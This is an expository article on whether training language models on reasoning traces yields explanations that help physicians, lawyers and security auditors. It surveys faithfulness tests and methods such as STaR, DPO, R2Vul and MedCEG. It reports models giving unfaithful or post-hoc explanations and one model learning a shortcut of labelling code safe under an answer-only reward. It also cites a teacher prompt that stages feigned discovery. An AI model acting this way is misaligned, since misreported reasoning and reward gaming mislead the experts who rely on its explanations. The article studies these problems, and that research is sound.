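# Training language models on reasoning traces: do the resulting explanations help domain experts?

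## Reasoning traces, explanations and four tests of an explanation

Training on reasoning traces adapts a language model to a task using worked examples that contain both the answer and the reasoning behind it. The trained model then writes out its own reasoning steps for new cases. The usual aim is higher accuracy. Another hope is that experts such as physicians, lawyers and security auditors (who review code for vulnerabilities) will find an argument easier to check than an answer alone.

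### Language models, tokens and fine-tuning

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of writing and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token better. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude, a family of models made by the AI company Anthropic, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. To answer a question, the model produces one token, appends it to the text and predicts the next token from everything so far. Writing down steps first can therefore change an answer, because the steps become part of the model's input.

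Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model on additional data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the output the model should reproduce. A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand contract clauses, each labeled "flag" or "accept". If the firm adds a paragraph of reasons to every label, it is training the model on reasoning traces.

A reasoning trace is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before or beside its answer, or that developers give it as training data. Researchers usually call it a chain of thought, and companies often call it "thinking". A user can get a trace by asking the model to work step by step, which doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can also train the model to produce traces, often using traces from a stronger model. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, distinguishes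 prompting from training. The distinction matters because an experiment on a model that was only prompted cannot show what training on traces does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) shows two answers to one riddle, adapted from real model output. The riddle describes a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high before the grinding and sits dry before the drowning. A model that answered straight away chose a sugar cube, then defended the choice line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean. Its trace is less tidy than the explanation for the wrong answer. At one point it notes that height and drowning hardly matter to a pencil or a candle and counts this in their favour, although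 the riddle makes it a point against them.

### Before the answer, after the answer, and in summary

Both models in the riddle gave reasons, but they gave them at different moments. Write *x* for the question, *t* for the trace and *y* for the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on language models for mobile networks, describes a model that reasons first with this formula:

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

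The model generates a trace from the question, then an answer from both the question and the trace. The trace can therefore influence the answer, but it has no effect if the model would give the same answers with the same probabilities whatever the trace contained. In that case, the probability of answer y given question x and the trace is just p(y | x).

When the model writes an explanation *e* after its answer *y*, the order changes to p(y | x) × p(e | x, y). The model fits the explanation to an answer it has already given, so the explanation cannot have influenced that answer, although it may still be true and well argued.

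A physician who reads an AI assistant's "thinking" is often reading a different model's summary of the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, states that the "thinking" text the company returns is a summary written by a different model, and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic maintains that the summaries preserve the key ideas. Many current Claude models return no thinking text by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers also get only the final output by default. They can switch on summaries, but receive the reasoning itself only in encrypted form.

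Anyone who runs a model with openly downloadable weights can read its whole trace, but the trace and the visible answer can disagree. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that in 55.4% of the cases where such models followed a misleading hint, the trace mentioned the hint and the answer left it out. The raw trace is also not always the best text to give a reader. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the traces that most improved the models' accuracy got the lowest interpretability ratings from people, and the researchers recommend separate explanations for users. "Explanation" therefore covers any text that a reader gets as the reasons for an answer, whether that is the raw trace, a summary of it or something the model wrote afterwards.

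### The hope

The argument that training on traces helps experts is that the model learns why to flag a contract clause as well as which clauses to flag, so it can give a lawyer reasons to compare with the contract instead of only a flag. Sim and Chen make a similar argument for medicine. If a model gives its reasoning for a diagnosis, they say, clinicians can clarify where the model and the expert disagree. They expect this transparency to build trust, which would lead to the models being used in clinical decisions and to better outcomes for patients.

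That argument depends on several claims, and it fails if any of them is false. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the text of its examples, and text that looks like a reason is easier to produce than a good reason. Even a good reason may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Trust in the model helps patients only when the model is right.

A misleading explanation can do more harm when its reader has more authority. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing explanation that misstates the reasoning may then be the worst outcome, because it has legal consequences. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*,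 worry similarly that doctors who accept an explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment.

### The four tests

An explanation can succeed or fail in at least four ways. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats three of them (faithfulness, plausibility and utility) as complementary dimensions of quality. Accuracy should be a separate, fourth test. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of the field, also lists truthfulness separately from faithfulness and plausibility.

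**Accuracy** is whether the statements in the explanation are true and its steps valid. Validity in professional work is looser than in mathematics. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) judges each step by whether a clinician could defend the inference on the evidence available at that point, rather than by strict logic. It also assesses the reasoning separately from the verdict, so a correct diagnosis reached through invalid steps should still score poorly for reasoning.

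**Faithfulness** is whether an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. It doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true of the contract or the patient. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation is an approximation that loses information, and there is nearly always some input on which it fails. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers use "faithful" for a different property, whether an output sticks to what the user supplied.

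**Plausibility** is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is accurate or faithful. Training pushes language models toward plausible explanations because it uses human arguments and often human preferences between answers.

**Usefulness**, which Sun calls utility, is whether readers decide better or faster with the explanation than without it. It depends on the reader and the task as much as on the text. The main risk is overreliance, which means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong.

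### One flagged clause

An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another, as an invented case shows. A hospital is buying software, and its lawyer runs the supplier's draft contract through a model. The model flags clause 14, under the heading "Limitation of liability", which caps the supplier's liability at three months' fees. Suppose the heading alone triggered the flag, because clauses under that heading were nearly always labelled "flag" in the training data.

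Now suppose the model explains that three months' fees would cover only a small part of the loss from a serious data breach. This is true, and the lawyer would agree with it, but it is not why the model flagged the clause. The model would still flag the clause if the cap were raised to ten years' fees under the same heading, and would not flag the original cap if it appeared under "General provisions". The lawyer loses nothing on this contract, but now believes that the model compares caps with likely losses. If the next contract has a low cap under a bland heading, the model will miss it and the lawyer will not check.

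Suppose instead the model explains that the clause makes no exception for breaches of confidentiality, so the cap would apply even if the supplier leaked patient records. A lawyer might write that sentence, and it raises a common worry about such clauses, but it is false because clause 19 contains that exception. A lawyer who reads on to clause 19 loses a few minutes, while one in a hurry might demand a change that the contract already includes. If the model had flagged clause 14 because it overlooked clause 19, the same false explanation would be faithful, because it would accurately report the model's mistaken reasoning.

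Or the model might accurately explain that clause 14 limits what the hospital can recover to the fees of the previous three months. But the lawyer has just read the clause and had already decided to negotiate it, so the explanation does not change the decision. The same explanation might help a hospital manager with no legal training, so results from lay readers cannot be assumed to apply to experts without further evidence.

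### What each kind of study can measure

**Ratings** are the most direct method. Researchers ask experts to score explanations. The scores mainly measure plausibility, along with accuracy as the rater perceives it. Perceived accuracy comes closer to real accuracy the more the rater checks. A lawyer would catch the false explanation above by opening clause 19, but probably not by reading the paragraph alone. Jiang and colleagues therefore want raters to score against reference criteria that clinicians have reviewed for each case, although they have not yet tested whether different raters using their rubric would agree.

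A rating cannot measure faithfulness, however carefully it is made. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jiang and colleagues likewise do not regard their own scores as evidence of the model's internal process or of benefit to patients. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, suggests a comparison for models that explain human choices, and its logic also applies here. A second system receives only the finished answer and writes reasons for it. If raters like its reasons as much as the original ones, their approval cannot show that the original reasons had anything to do with how the answer was produced.

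Testing faithfulness requires **interventions**, in which researchers change something and see how the answer responds. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists three ways to alter a trace: cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. Agarwal and colleagues explain how to measure the effect of cutting it short. Researchers stop the trace at various points, make the model answer at once, and record how often that answer matches the one it gives after the full trace. They plot the share of matching answers against the fraction of the trace kept, and measure the area above the curve. If the early answer always matches, the area is zero, and the model had probably settled on its answer before it wrote the steps. If the share rises in a straight line from 40% with no trace to 100% with all of it, the area is 0.3. The area may also be low because the question is easy and the model doesn't need the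 steps, even if they are sound.

Altering the trace can show that it affects the answer, but not whether it leaves out another cause. Researchers look for such causes by changing the input. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model judges whether it is plausible that the footballer David Silva took a throw-in. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the two labels were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentions the option's position. Moving the hospital's liability cap under another heading would be the same type of test. It would work even on an explanation written after the answer, when cutting the explanation short could not change the answer. Tests that alter the trace also require one that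 researchers can read and edit, which rules out models that release only a summary and an encrypted copy.

Testing whether an explanation is useful requires a **randomized comparison**. Researchers randomly assign some readers to see the model's answer with an explanation and others to see the answer alone, then compare how well and how fast they decide. Uplift studies use a different baseline. Bengio and colleagues define them as comparisons of people who have an AI system with people who have some relevant alternative, such as internet access without AI. That design measures the value of the whole system. A lawyer might gain a lot from the model's flags and nothing from its reasons, and researchers can detect this only if they include a group that sees the flags without the reasons.

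The average score can also be misleading. Suppose lawyers must flag or accept each of 100 clauses, with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, they follow the model 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and so decide 62 clauses correctly. Now suppose explanations only make the model more persuasive, so that lawyers follow it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They decide 74 clauses correctly, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad and now follow 18 of the model's 20 errors instead of 14. To detect overreliance, researchers have to report experts' accuracy separately for the cases the model gets wrong.

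Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and would make better decisions without learning how the system reached any of its answers.

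## How models are trained on reasoning traces

Researchers trained models on written explanations years before companies sold "reasoning models". The main change since then is who writes the explanations. Paid crowdworkers wrote them at first, later the model being trained wrote its own, and now a larger model usually writes them.

### A short history

For *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues hired crowdworkers to explain the labels in a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each label records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained the label, "contradiction", by writing that someone who holds a stick is using their hands. The researchers graded 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was almost 20%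 for pairs where the first sentence implies the second, partly because workers often gave only one of several reasons.

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on human explanations so that it could write new ones. A second model used the new explanations to answer multiple-choice questions and got 72% right. The researchers estimated that it would have reached 90% if the generated explanations had contained everything in the human ones.

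Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, prompted a model with only about ten example explanations and had it reason through thousands of questions. They fine-tuned the model on the traces that ended in the correct answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. On a test of commonsense questions, their model scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me How It's Done*, reported that explanations also helped at 60 million parameters (weights), about a hundredth of the size of the STaR model.

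The current method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples for two or three passes. In this method, called distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek got better small models this way than by training them directly with reinforcement learning, which it had used to train R1.

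### Where the traces come from

Experts could write every trace, but their time is expensive, so some projects ask them for advice instead. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find vulnerabilities in code. They gave each piece of code to two teacher models, eight times each, and kept the shortest trace that reached the right answer. When every attempt failed, they wrote advice on that type of flaw and had the teachers try again. For attacks that reach files outside a permitted folder, the advice included checking how the program resolves file paths. They wrote 73 pieces of advice on 19 types of flaw, which yielded about 30% more usable data. They left the advice out of the student model's training prompts because nobody would supply it in real use.

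Keeping a trace because its answer is right assumes that the reasoning is right too. Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) make this assumption in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* and acknowledge that it may not always hold. The assumption is weakest when there are few possible answers. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly about 60 of 100 contract clauses, gets all of those right, and guesses on the other 40. If the options are "flag" and "accept", about 20 guesses will be right, so the filter will keep about 80 traces, a quarter of them unsound. With five options, it would keep about 68 traces, of which about 8 (12%) would be unsound. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no tasks yield many poor rationales, and they leave filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks as an open problem.

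Filtering for correct answers also doesn't make a weak teacher as good as a strong one. In *Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models*, Cai, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on traces from two teachers that had answered the same financial questions, keeping only traces with correct answers. Traces from R1 raised the model's accuracy from 71.1% to 75.0%, while traces from a small student of R1 lowered it to 60.2%. The weaker teacher probably also supplied fewer correct traces, so trace quality may not explain the whole difference.

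A teacher writing a hindsight rationale sees the correct answer and gives reasons for it, so the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. In STaR, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint on questions it had failed, then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had reasoned unaided. The model draws an ordinary trace r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and a hindsight rationale from p(r | x, y), where y is the correct answer. Camburu's crowdworkers also wrote hindsight rationales, because they saw the label first.

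A writer who already knows the answer can skip working it out. Some of STaR's failures took the form "the answer must be a place with property P, this is a place with property P, so this is the answer", without showing why the property applied.

Basing explanations on expert documents puts more specialist knowledge into the training data, but it can also add facts that the student model has no way to find. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a teacher model the code and the public record of each software flaw, and had it turn them into a step-by-step explanation. One of these explanations includes the detail that the flaw affects versions of a program before 23.1.2, which comes from the public record and appears nowhere in the function being explained. A student that has to reproduce such details from the code alone is being trained to state things it cannot see.

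### What supervised fine-tuning optimizes

For an input x, a trace r and an answer y, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

loss = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

The first term gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to write the training trace, and the second gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to give the training answer after that trace. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes STaR's training using the combined probability p(y, r | x), which gives the same loss. Both terms are sums over tokens. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01.

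Suppose the trace has 199 tokens and the answer, "flag" or "accept", has one. The answer then supplies one of the 200 terms in the loss. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the total loss by 0.68. The total falls by the same amount if the average loss on the trace tokens drops by 0.0034, which can happen, for example, when the model gets slightly better at predicting the teacher's stock phrases.

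The imbalance is less severe than it looks, because a good trace makes the right answer easier to predict. But the loss doesn't measure whether the trace is true. *VCORE* (2025) points out that traces from teacher models often contain hallucinated tokens, which the standard loss weights the same as all the others. If a training trace cites clause 19 where it should cite clause 14, the student's loss falls when it learns to write 19.

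### Giving the answer more weight

One remedy is to change the weights. Camburu and colleagues noticed that the explanation loss was much larger than the label loss, because it adds up over many words, and used

loss = α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss)

Among values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.6 gave the best label accuracy. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, also gives the trace and the answer separate weights, but lowers the trace's weight toward the answer's as training proceeds. Training therefore emphasizes the form of the reasoning first and puts more emphasis on correctness later. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also emphasizes the key answer tokens.

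Other methods select individual tokens within the trace for training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces tokens one at a time and trains only on those whose replacement makes the answer wrong. For example, it skips "calculate" if the answer is still correct after replacing it with "determine". This suits a developer who wants correct answers, but it suits explanations less well because a wrong date or dosage can mislead a reader even if it doesn't affect the answer.

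A second remedy is to train the answer and the explanation as separate tasks, with one loss for p(y | x) and another for p(r | x). VulLLM, a comparison model in Weyssow and colleagues' study, was trained to detect, locate and explain vulnerabilities as separate tasks, but it gives only a verdict when it is used. Separate training lets developers choose how much weight each task gets and skip the explanation when nobody needs it. However, an answer and an explanation that are generated separately can disagree.

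The third is to put the answer first, which changes the loss to

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

When the answer comes first, it still supplies only one term in 200 of the training loss, but the model has to predict it from the input alone, without the teacher's trace. In *e-SNLI*, the answer-first model labelled slightly more pairs correctly than the explanation-first models. However, an explanation generated after the answer cannot influence it.

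### Training on better and worse explanations

Supervised fine-tuning uses only examples to imitate. Preference optimization also uses examples to avoid. Each training item contains an input x, a better output r⁺ and a worse one r⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used version, compares the model's probabilities p with those of a frozen copy from before this stage, p₀:

margin = log [p(r⁺ | x) / p₀(r⁺ | x)] − log [p(r⁻ | x) / p₀(r⁻ | x)]

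loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the margin. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the better explanation by 4 and lowers that of the worse one by 6, the margin becomes 10. With β = 0.1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

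The margin would also be 10 if the better explanation's log-probability fell by 5 and the worse one's fell by 15. The loss would be the same, even though the model would have become less likely to write the better explanation. DPO trains on the contrast between two texts, so its effect depends heavily on how they differ.

Cai and colleagues took the model that had reached 75.0% accuracy after training on R1's traces and trained it further on several kinds of pairs, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 69.7% when the correct answers came from R1 and the wrong ones from its small student. It rose to 78.6% when both came from the model being trained. The first kind of pair may have done worse because outputs from two different models differ in style as well as correctness. All the pairs were ranked by their final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning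 steps improved.

### R2Vul: arguing for the right verdict and the wrong one

Weyssow and colleagues applied preference optimization to explanations of software vulnerabilities. They collected functions, written in five programming languages, that programmers had changed while fixing known vulnerabilities. Many such changes are unrelated to the vulnerability, so the researchers had GPT-4o score how responsible each function was for it and kept only those with the top score. Three of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and confirmed 93 by majority vote. Adding safe functions brought the dataset to more than 18,000 samples.

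A teacher model with 32 billion parameters then explained each function, knowing the correct label. For vulnerable functions its explanation had to have four parts:

1. the specific code that causes the problem
2. how that code creates a vulnerability
3. what an attacker could do with it
4. how the case relates to the public record of the flaw and to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses

The template for safe functions was shorter and covered why the code is secure. To get a flawed explanation of the same function, the researchers swapped its label. When a vulnerable function was labeled safe, the teacher model generated an argument that it was safe.

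The researchers trained three students, the largest with 7 billion parameters, using a method called ORPO. Its loss is

loss = (supervised loss on the valid explanation) + λ × (−log σ(log [odds(r⁺) / odds(r⁻)]))

Here odds(r) is p(r | x) / (1 − p(r | x)), and λ was 0.3. The term multiplied by λ is 0.69 if the valid and flawed explanations have the same odds, and 0.41 if the valid one's odds are twice as high. The supervised term counteracts the weakness of DPO described above because it raises the loss if the valid explanation becomes less likely.

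A comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the valid explanations alone isolates the effect of the flawed ones. The table shows this comparison for the student model with 1.5 billion parameters. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags).

| Language | F1, valid explanations only | F1, valid and flawed explanations |
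|---|---|---|
| C# | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| JavaScript | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| Java | 79.2 | 85.5 |
| Python | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| C | 70.8 | 76.8 |

The gain is consistent, though the C# test set is tiny. The C# percentages work out to 20 correct flags out of 22 for R2Vul and 20 out of 24 for the other model, a difference of two false alarms.

Half of the functions in these tests were vulnerable, a far higher share than a security auditor would normally face. When the researchers added enough safe Java functions to outnumber the vulnerable ones ten to one, R2Vul's F1 fell to 39.2, still ahead of the 35.4 from training on valid explanations only. If recall stayed at 92%, as in the balanced test, about three of every four flags were false alarms, each with a detailed explanation of a vulnerability that does not exist.

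Two outside annotators with security expertise ranked explanations for 100 functions and put R2Vul's first in 92% and 93% of cases. Rankings by two models were similar. But the only other explanations came from an untrained model of the same size, prompted to reason and check itself, and an older model that labeled nearly every function vulnerable. The annotators did not see explanations from the student trained only on valid explanations, so the ranking is not evidence that adding flawed explanations to the training data improved the explanations the student wrote.

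The pairs are also limited in that every flawed explanation defends the wrong verdict. The student is never trained on two explanations that reach the same correct verdict, one for good reasons and one for bad, which is the distinction an auditor reading a true alarm would care about. Smart-LLaMA-DPO, a model for finding flaws in blockchain programs, also uses preference pairs.

### Rewarding only the answer

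Reinforcement learning can work without written traces, as long as there is a way to check answers. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at a question, and each gets a score. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, suppose six of eight attempts at a diagnosis are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.75, so each right attempt is 0.25 above average and each wrong one is 0.75 below.

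All six correct attempts get the same credit for every token in their traces, even if one weighed the symptoms properly and another misread the scan and guessed. The reward does not constrain the trace as long as the answer is right. STaR is a simple related method whose filter also gives full credit to any trace that ends in the correct answer.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by reinforcement learning without any example traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that the resulting output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added example traces and supervised fine-tuning to fix these problems.

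In medicine, *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined AlphaMed-8B, a model that another team had trained with a reward for answers only. AlphaMed scored 75.4% on a set of medical exam questions, the same as the paper's own model. But model judges gave its reasoning 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence on cases it had answered correctly. In one case about a skin condition, AlphaMed named the diagnosis in its third step, before it discussed the biopsy, and later gave the same diagnosis as its conclusion. A human expert scored that trace 0 for coherence. The two models had different training data, so the reward may not account for the whole difference in coherence.

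Rewarding a model for correct answers can fail to improve its answers. Nie and colleagues tried this on VulnLLM-R after the supervised stage, giving the top score only when the model got both the verdict and the type of flaw right. The model began to label more of the vulnerable code as safe. The researchers suspect that it had learned a shortcut, since answering "safe" is much simpler than naming the correct flaw.

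### MedCEG: rewarding the reasoning

Mu and colleagues wanted a reward that also covers the trace, so they needed a reference to compare it with. They selected difficult medical questions, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them with reasons, and kept only the responses with the correct answer. Three other models broke each response into links such as "biopsy – confirms – carcinoma", and the researchers accepted a link if at least two of the models found it. They then worked backward from the correct answer, kept the links that led to it, and removed shortcuts. If the reasoning went from A to B to C, they deleted any direct link from A to C. They built about 10,000 of these structures, which they call critical evidence graphs.

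During reinforcement learning, a model extracts the links from each new trace and compares them with the graph. Three measures make up the score for reasoning:

- Node coverage is how closely the concepts in the trace match those in the graph, on average.
- Structural correctness is the share of the graph's links that the trace contains.
- Chain completeness is the share of the graph's links that the trace contains in one connected piece.

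The score is a weighted sum of node coverage (0.5), structural correctness (0.3) and chain completeness (0.2). For example, a graph might have five concepts in a row, joined by four links, from "crushing chest pain" to "heart attack". Suppose a trace includes all five concepts but leaves out the third link. Node coverage is 1 and structural correctness is 3/4. Chain completeness is 2/4, because the missing link cuts off the fourth one. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.825.

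The total reward is the sum of 0.6 for a correct answer, 0.3 times the reasoning score, and 0.1 for the right format. A correct answer with worthless reasoning could therefore earn 0.7, more than the 0.4 for a wrong answer with perfect reasoning. Among correct answers, those with better reasoning earn more. When the researchers removed the reasoning reward, reinforcement learning improved accuracy only marginally over the supervised stage.

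All three measures count how much of the graph the trace recovers, and none penalizes extra claims. A trace could therefore invent a lab result and still get full marks if it contained every link in the graph, while a physician who reached the same diagnosis by another valid route would lose marks. Anything Gemini got wrong or left out is also wrong or missing in the graphs. In a sample of 1,000 cases with published reports, a model judged that Gemini's reasons covered 82% of the key evidence in those reports. In law, court judgments can supply rubrics for a similar comparison.

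On a ten-point scale, model judges gave MedCEG's reasoning 8.64 and the next-best model's 7.89. To check the judges, human experts scored 500 responses, 100 from each of five models. The experts' scores were within half a point of the judges' average in 73.6% of cases. This is moderate support for the judges' scores, since each criterion is scored from 0 to 2 and half a point is a quarter of that range. The experts also checked only the judges' scores for the finished models, not whether the graph-based reward matches experts' judgments of which traces are good.

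### Correcting traces before training

*Audited Reasoning Refinement* (Bhattacharyya, Riazi and Rooshenas, 2025) repairs bad traces instead of filtering them out. The task was to find mistakes in database diagrams like those students draw, such as a hospital diagram that doesn't require every health record to belong to a patient. The researchers planted 11 types of mistakes in textbook diagrams, so they knew exactly what a good trace should mention.

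A base model examined each diagram and wrote a trace. GPT-4o then checked the trace against a rubric for that diagram, deleted false claims and added explanations of mistakes the trace had missed. After each round the researchers computed F1 against the planted mistakes, and they stopped when it no longer changed much or after five rounds. In a second stage, GPT-4o polished the style, stopping if F1 dropped. This check matters because polishing makes a trace more plausible whether or not it is accurate. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the corrected traces and applied DPO, with the corrected traces as the preferred outputs and the fine-tuned model's own attempts as the rejected ones. Finally, they used the same two steps to train the model to write feedback for students based on its reasoning.

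On 150 diagrams of a database that was not in the training data, the full method reached an average F1 of 76, compared with 74 for GPT-4o and 59 for the base model. Training the base model only on corrected feedback, without the traces, gave 42, or 65 with DPO added. GPT-4o did both the correcting and the grading, which could favour the method. But the full method also did better when experts reviewed 60 pieces of feedback on real student work. Its F1 for judging whether students had correctly shown how many records a relationship can join was 84, compared with 60 for GPT-4o.

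Training on corrected traces worked better than training on feedback alone, but the researchers did not train a model on the uncorrected traces, so we don't know how much the correction itself contributed. The method also depended on a complete list of the mistakes in every diagram. Lawyers and physicians rarely have such a list for a contract or a patient, so an automatic auditor in those fields would have to identify the false statements in a trace without one.

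## What the trained explanations look like

A model trained on written reasoning learns the form of its examples as well as their content, so developers who prepare the examples also decide what kind of explanation experts will read. Some developers train on long traces in which a teacher model works through a problem step by step. Others condense those traces, fit them into a template, or give a model the answer and ask it to write the reasons.

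### One question in four forms

The four texts below are invented illustrations. A hospital wants to leave a software contract that ends on 31 December. Under clause 8, the contract renews for a year unless the hospital gives at least 90 days' notice. Under clause 21, notice takes effect on receipt. The hospital posted its letter on 29 September, and the supplier received it on 5 October. Does the contract renew?

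A long exploratory trace might read:

> Okay, does it renew? Clause 8 needs 90 days before 31 December. The letter went out on 29 September. That's 1 + 31 + 30 + 31 = 93 days, so it's in time. No renewal. Wait, does posting count, or arrival? Clause 21: notice takes effect on receipt. It arrived on 5 October. 26 + 30 + 31 = 87. That's under 90, so the notice was late and the contract renews. Let me recount. 26, 56, 87. Yes. It renews.

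The training data for this form keeps the teacher's false starts, so the student learns to produce them too. A lawyer can see that the model considered the posting date and why it dropped it. But the trace reaches the opposite conclusion before it gets to the deciding fact, and real traces are many times longer than this example. To make traces easier to follow, Felder, Miller and colleagues tested grouping the steps of a raw trace under short summaries that readers can open (*ReTrace*, 2025). Eighteen people from varied backgrounds understood the model's reasoning more accurately this way than from the raw text, and found it less effort. In an earlier session, four experts in machine learning and visualization all read the summaries first and then opened only the parts they wanted.

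A summary of the same trace is much shorter:

> I compared the notice date with the 90-day deadline, considered whether posting or receipt counts, and found that the notice was late.

The lawyer can learn from this which issue to check, but not where to look or that the model first reached the opposite answer. Developers can train a model to write at several lengths. *ControlMed* (2025) used language models to condense long medical traces into short, medium and long versions, and labelled each with a marker so that users could later choose a length.

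A fixed template puts each element in a known place:

> Deciding fact: the supplier received the notice on 5 October.
> Quotation: "notice takes effect on receipt" (clause 21).
> Reasoning: clause 8 requires 90 days, and 5 October is 87 days before 31 December.
> Conclusion: the contract renews.

R2Vul's four-part explanations are of this kind, and the training data for *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model, uses a separate reasoning pattern for each of four types of clinical question. Templates also allow some automatic checking. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) prompted a model to support each risk factor in a patient's record with an exact quotation and a citation, then used string matching to flag quotations missing from the cited note. Such a check would confirm that the quoted words are in clause 21 but miss a later clause that overrides them. Templates may also teach students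 less than they seem to. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), which compares templated and free-form traces for training chest X-ray models, suggests that templates are easy to predict token by token and so encourage models to memorize the pattern.

An explanation written after the answer is usually the easiest to read:

> The contract renews. Clause 8 requires 90 days' notice, and under clause 21 notice counts from receipt. The supplier received the letter only 87 days before the contract ended.

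Every sentence supports the answer, and the lawyer can check each one against the contract. The explanation leaves out the false start, so nothing in it shows that the posting date could have led to a different answer. Models learn this style from hindsight rationales. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) prompts the teacher for three to five sentences that explain the correct answer and ignore unrelated context. The student then learns to write such sentences before its answer, so its explanation can read as if it was written afterwards even though it comes first.

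An explanation can also sound exploratory when the teacher model was given the answer in advance. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the teacher the correct answer, tells it not to mention that answer, and instructs it to present useful leads "as if you discovered them yourself". The prompt also suggests wording for expressing doubt, beginning with "Wait". The hesitations a physician reads in a student model's explanation may therefore imitate a style that the teacher was told to use.

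### Length and other habits of the teacher

Student models write responses about as long as their teacher's. In *Learning to Reason* (2025), Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues collected answers to the same maths problems from R1 and gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. They kept 242,000 problems that both teachers had solved and trained two 12-billion-parameter models on each set of traces. On a test of 500 problems, one student averaged 14,293 tokens after training on R1's traces and 3,456 after training on gpt-oss's, with nearly the same accuracy. The other student had already seen R1's traces in earlier training, but it also wrote shorter responses after training on gpt-oss's.

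Shortening the training traces has a similar effect. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) pruned 30% of each training trace, and the student's traces shrank from 189 tokens to 134. The length of a trace thus depends mostly on the training data, so an expert should not take it as a sign of care.

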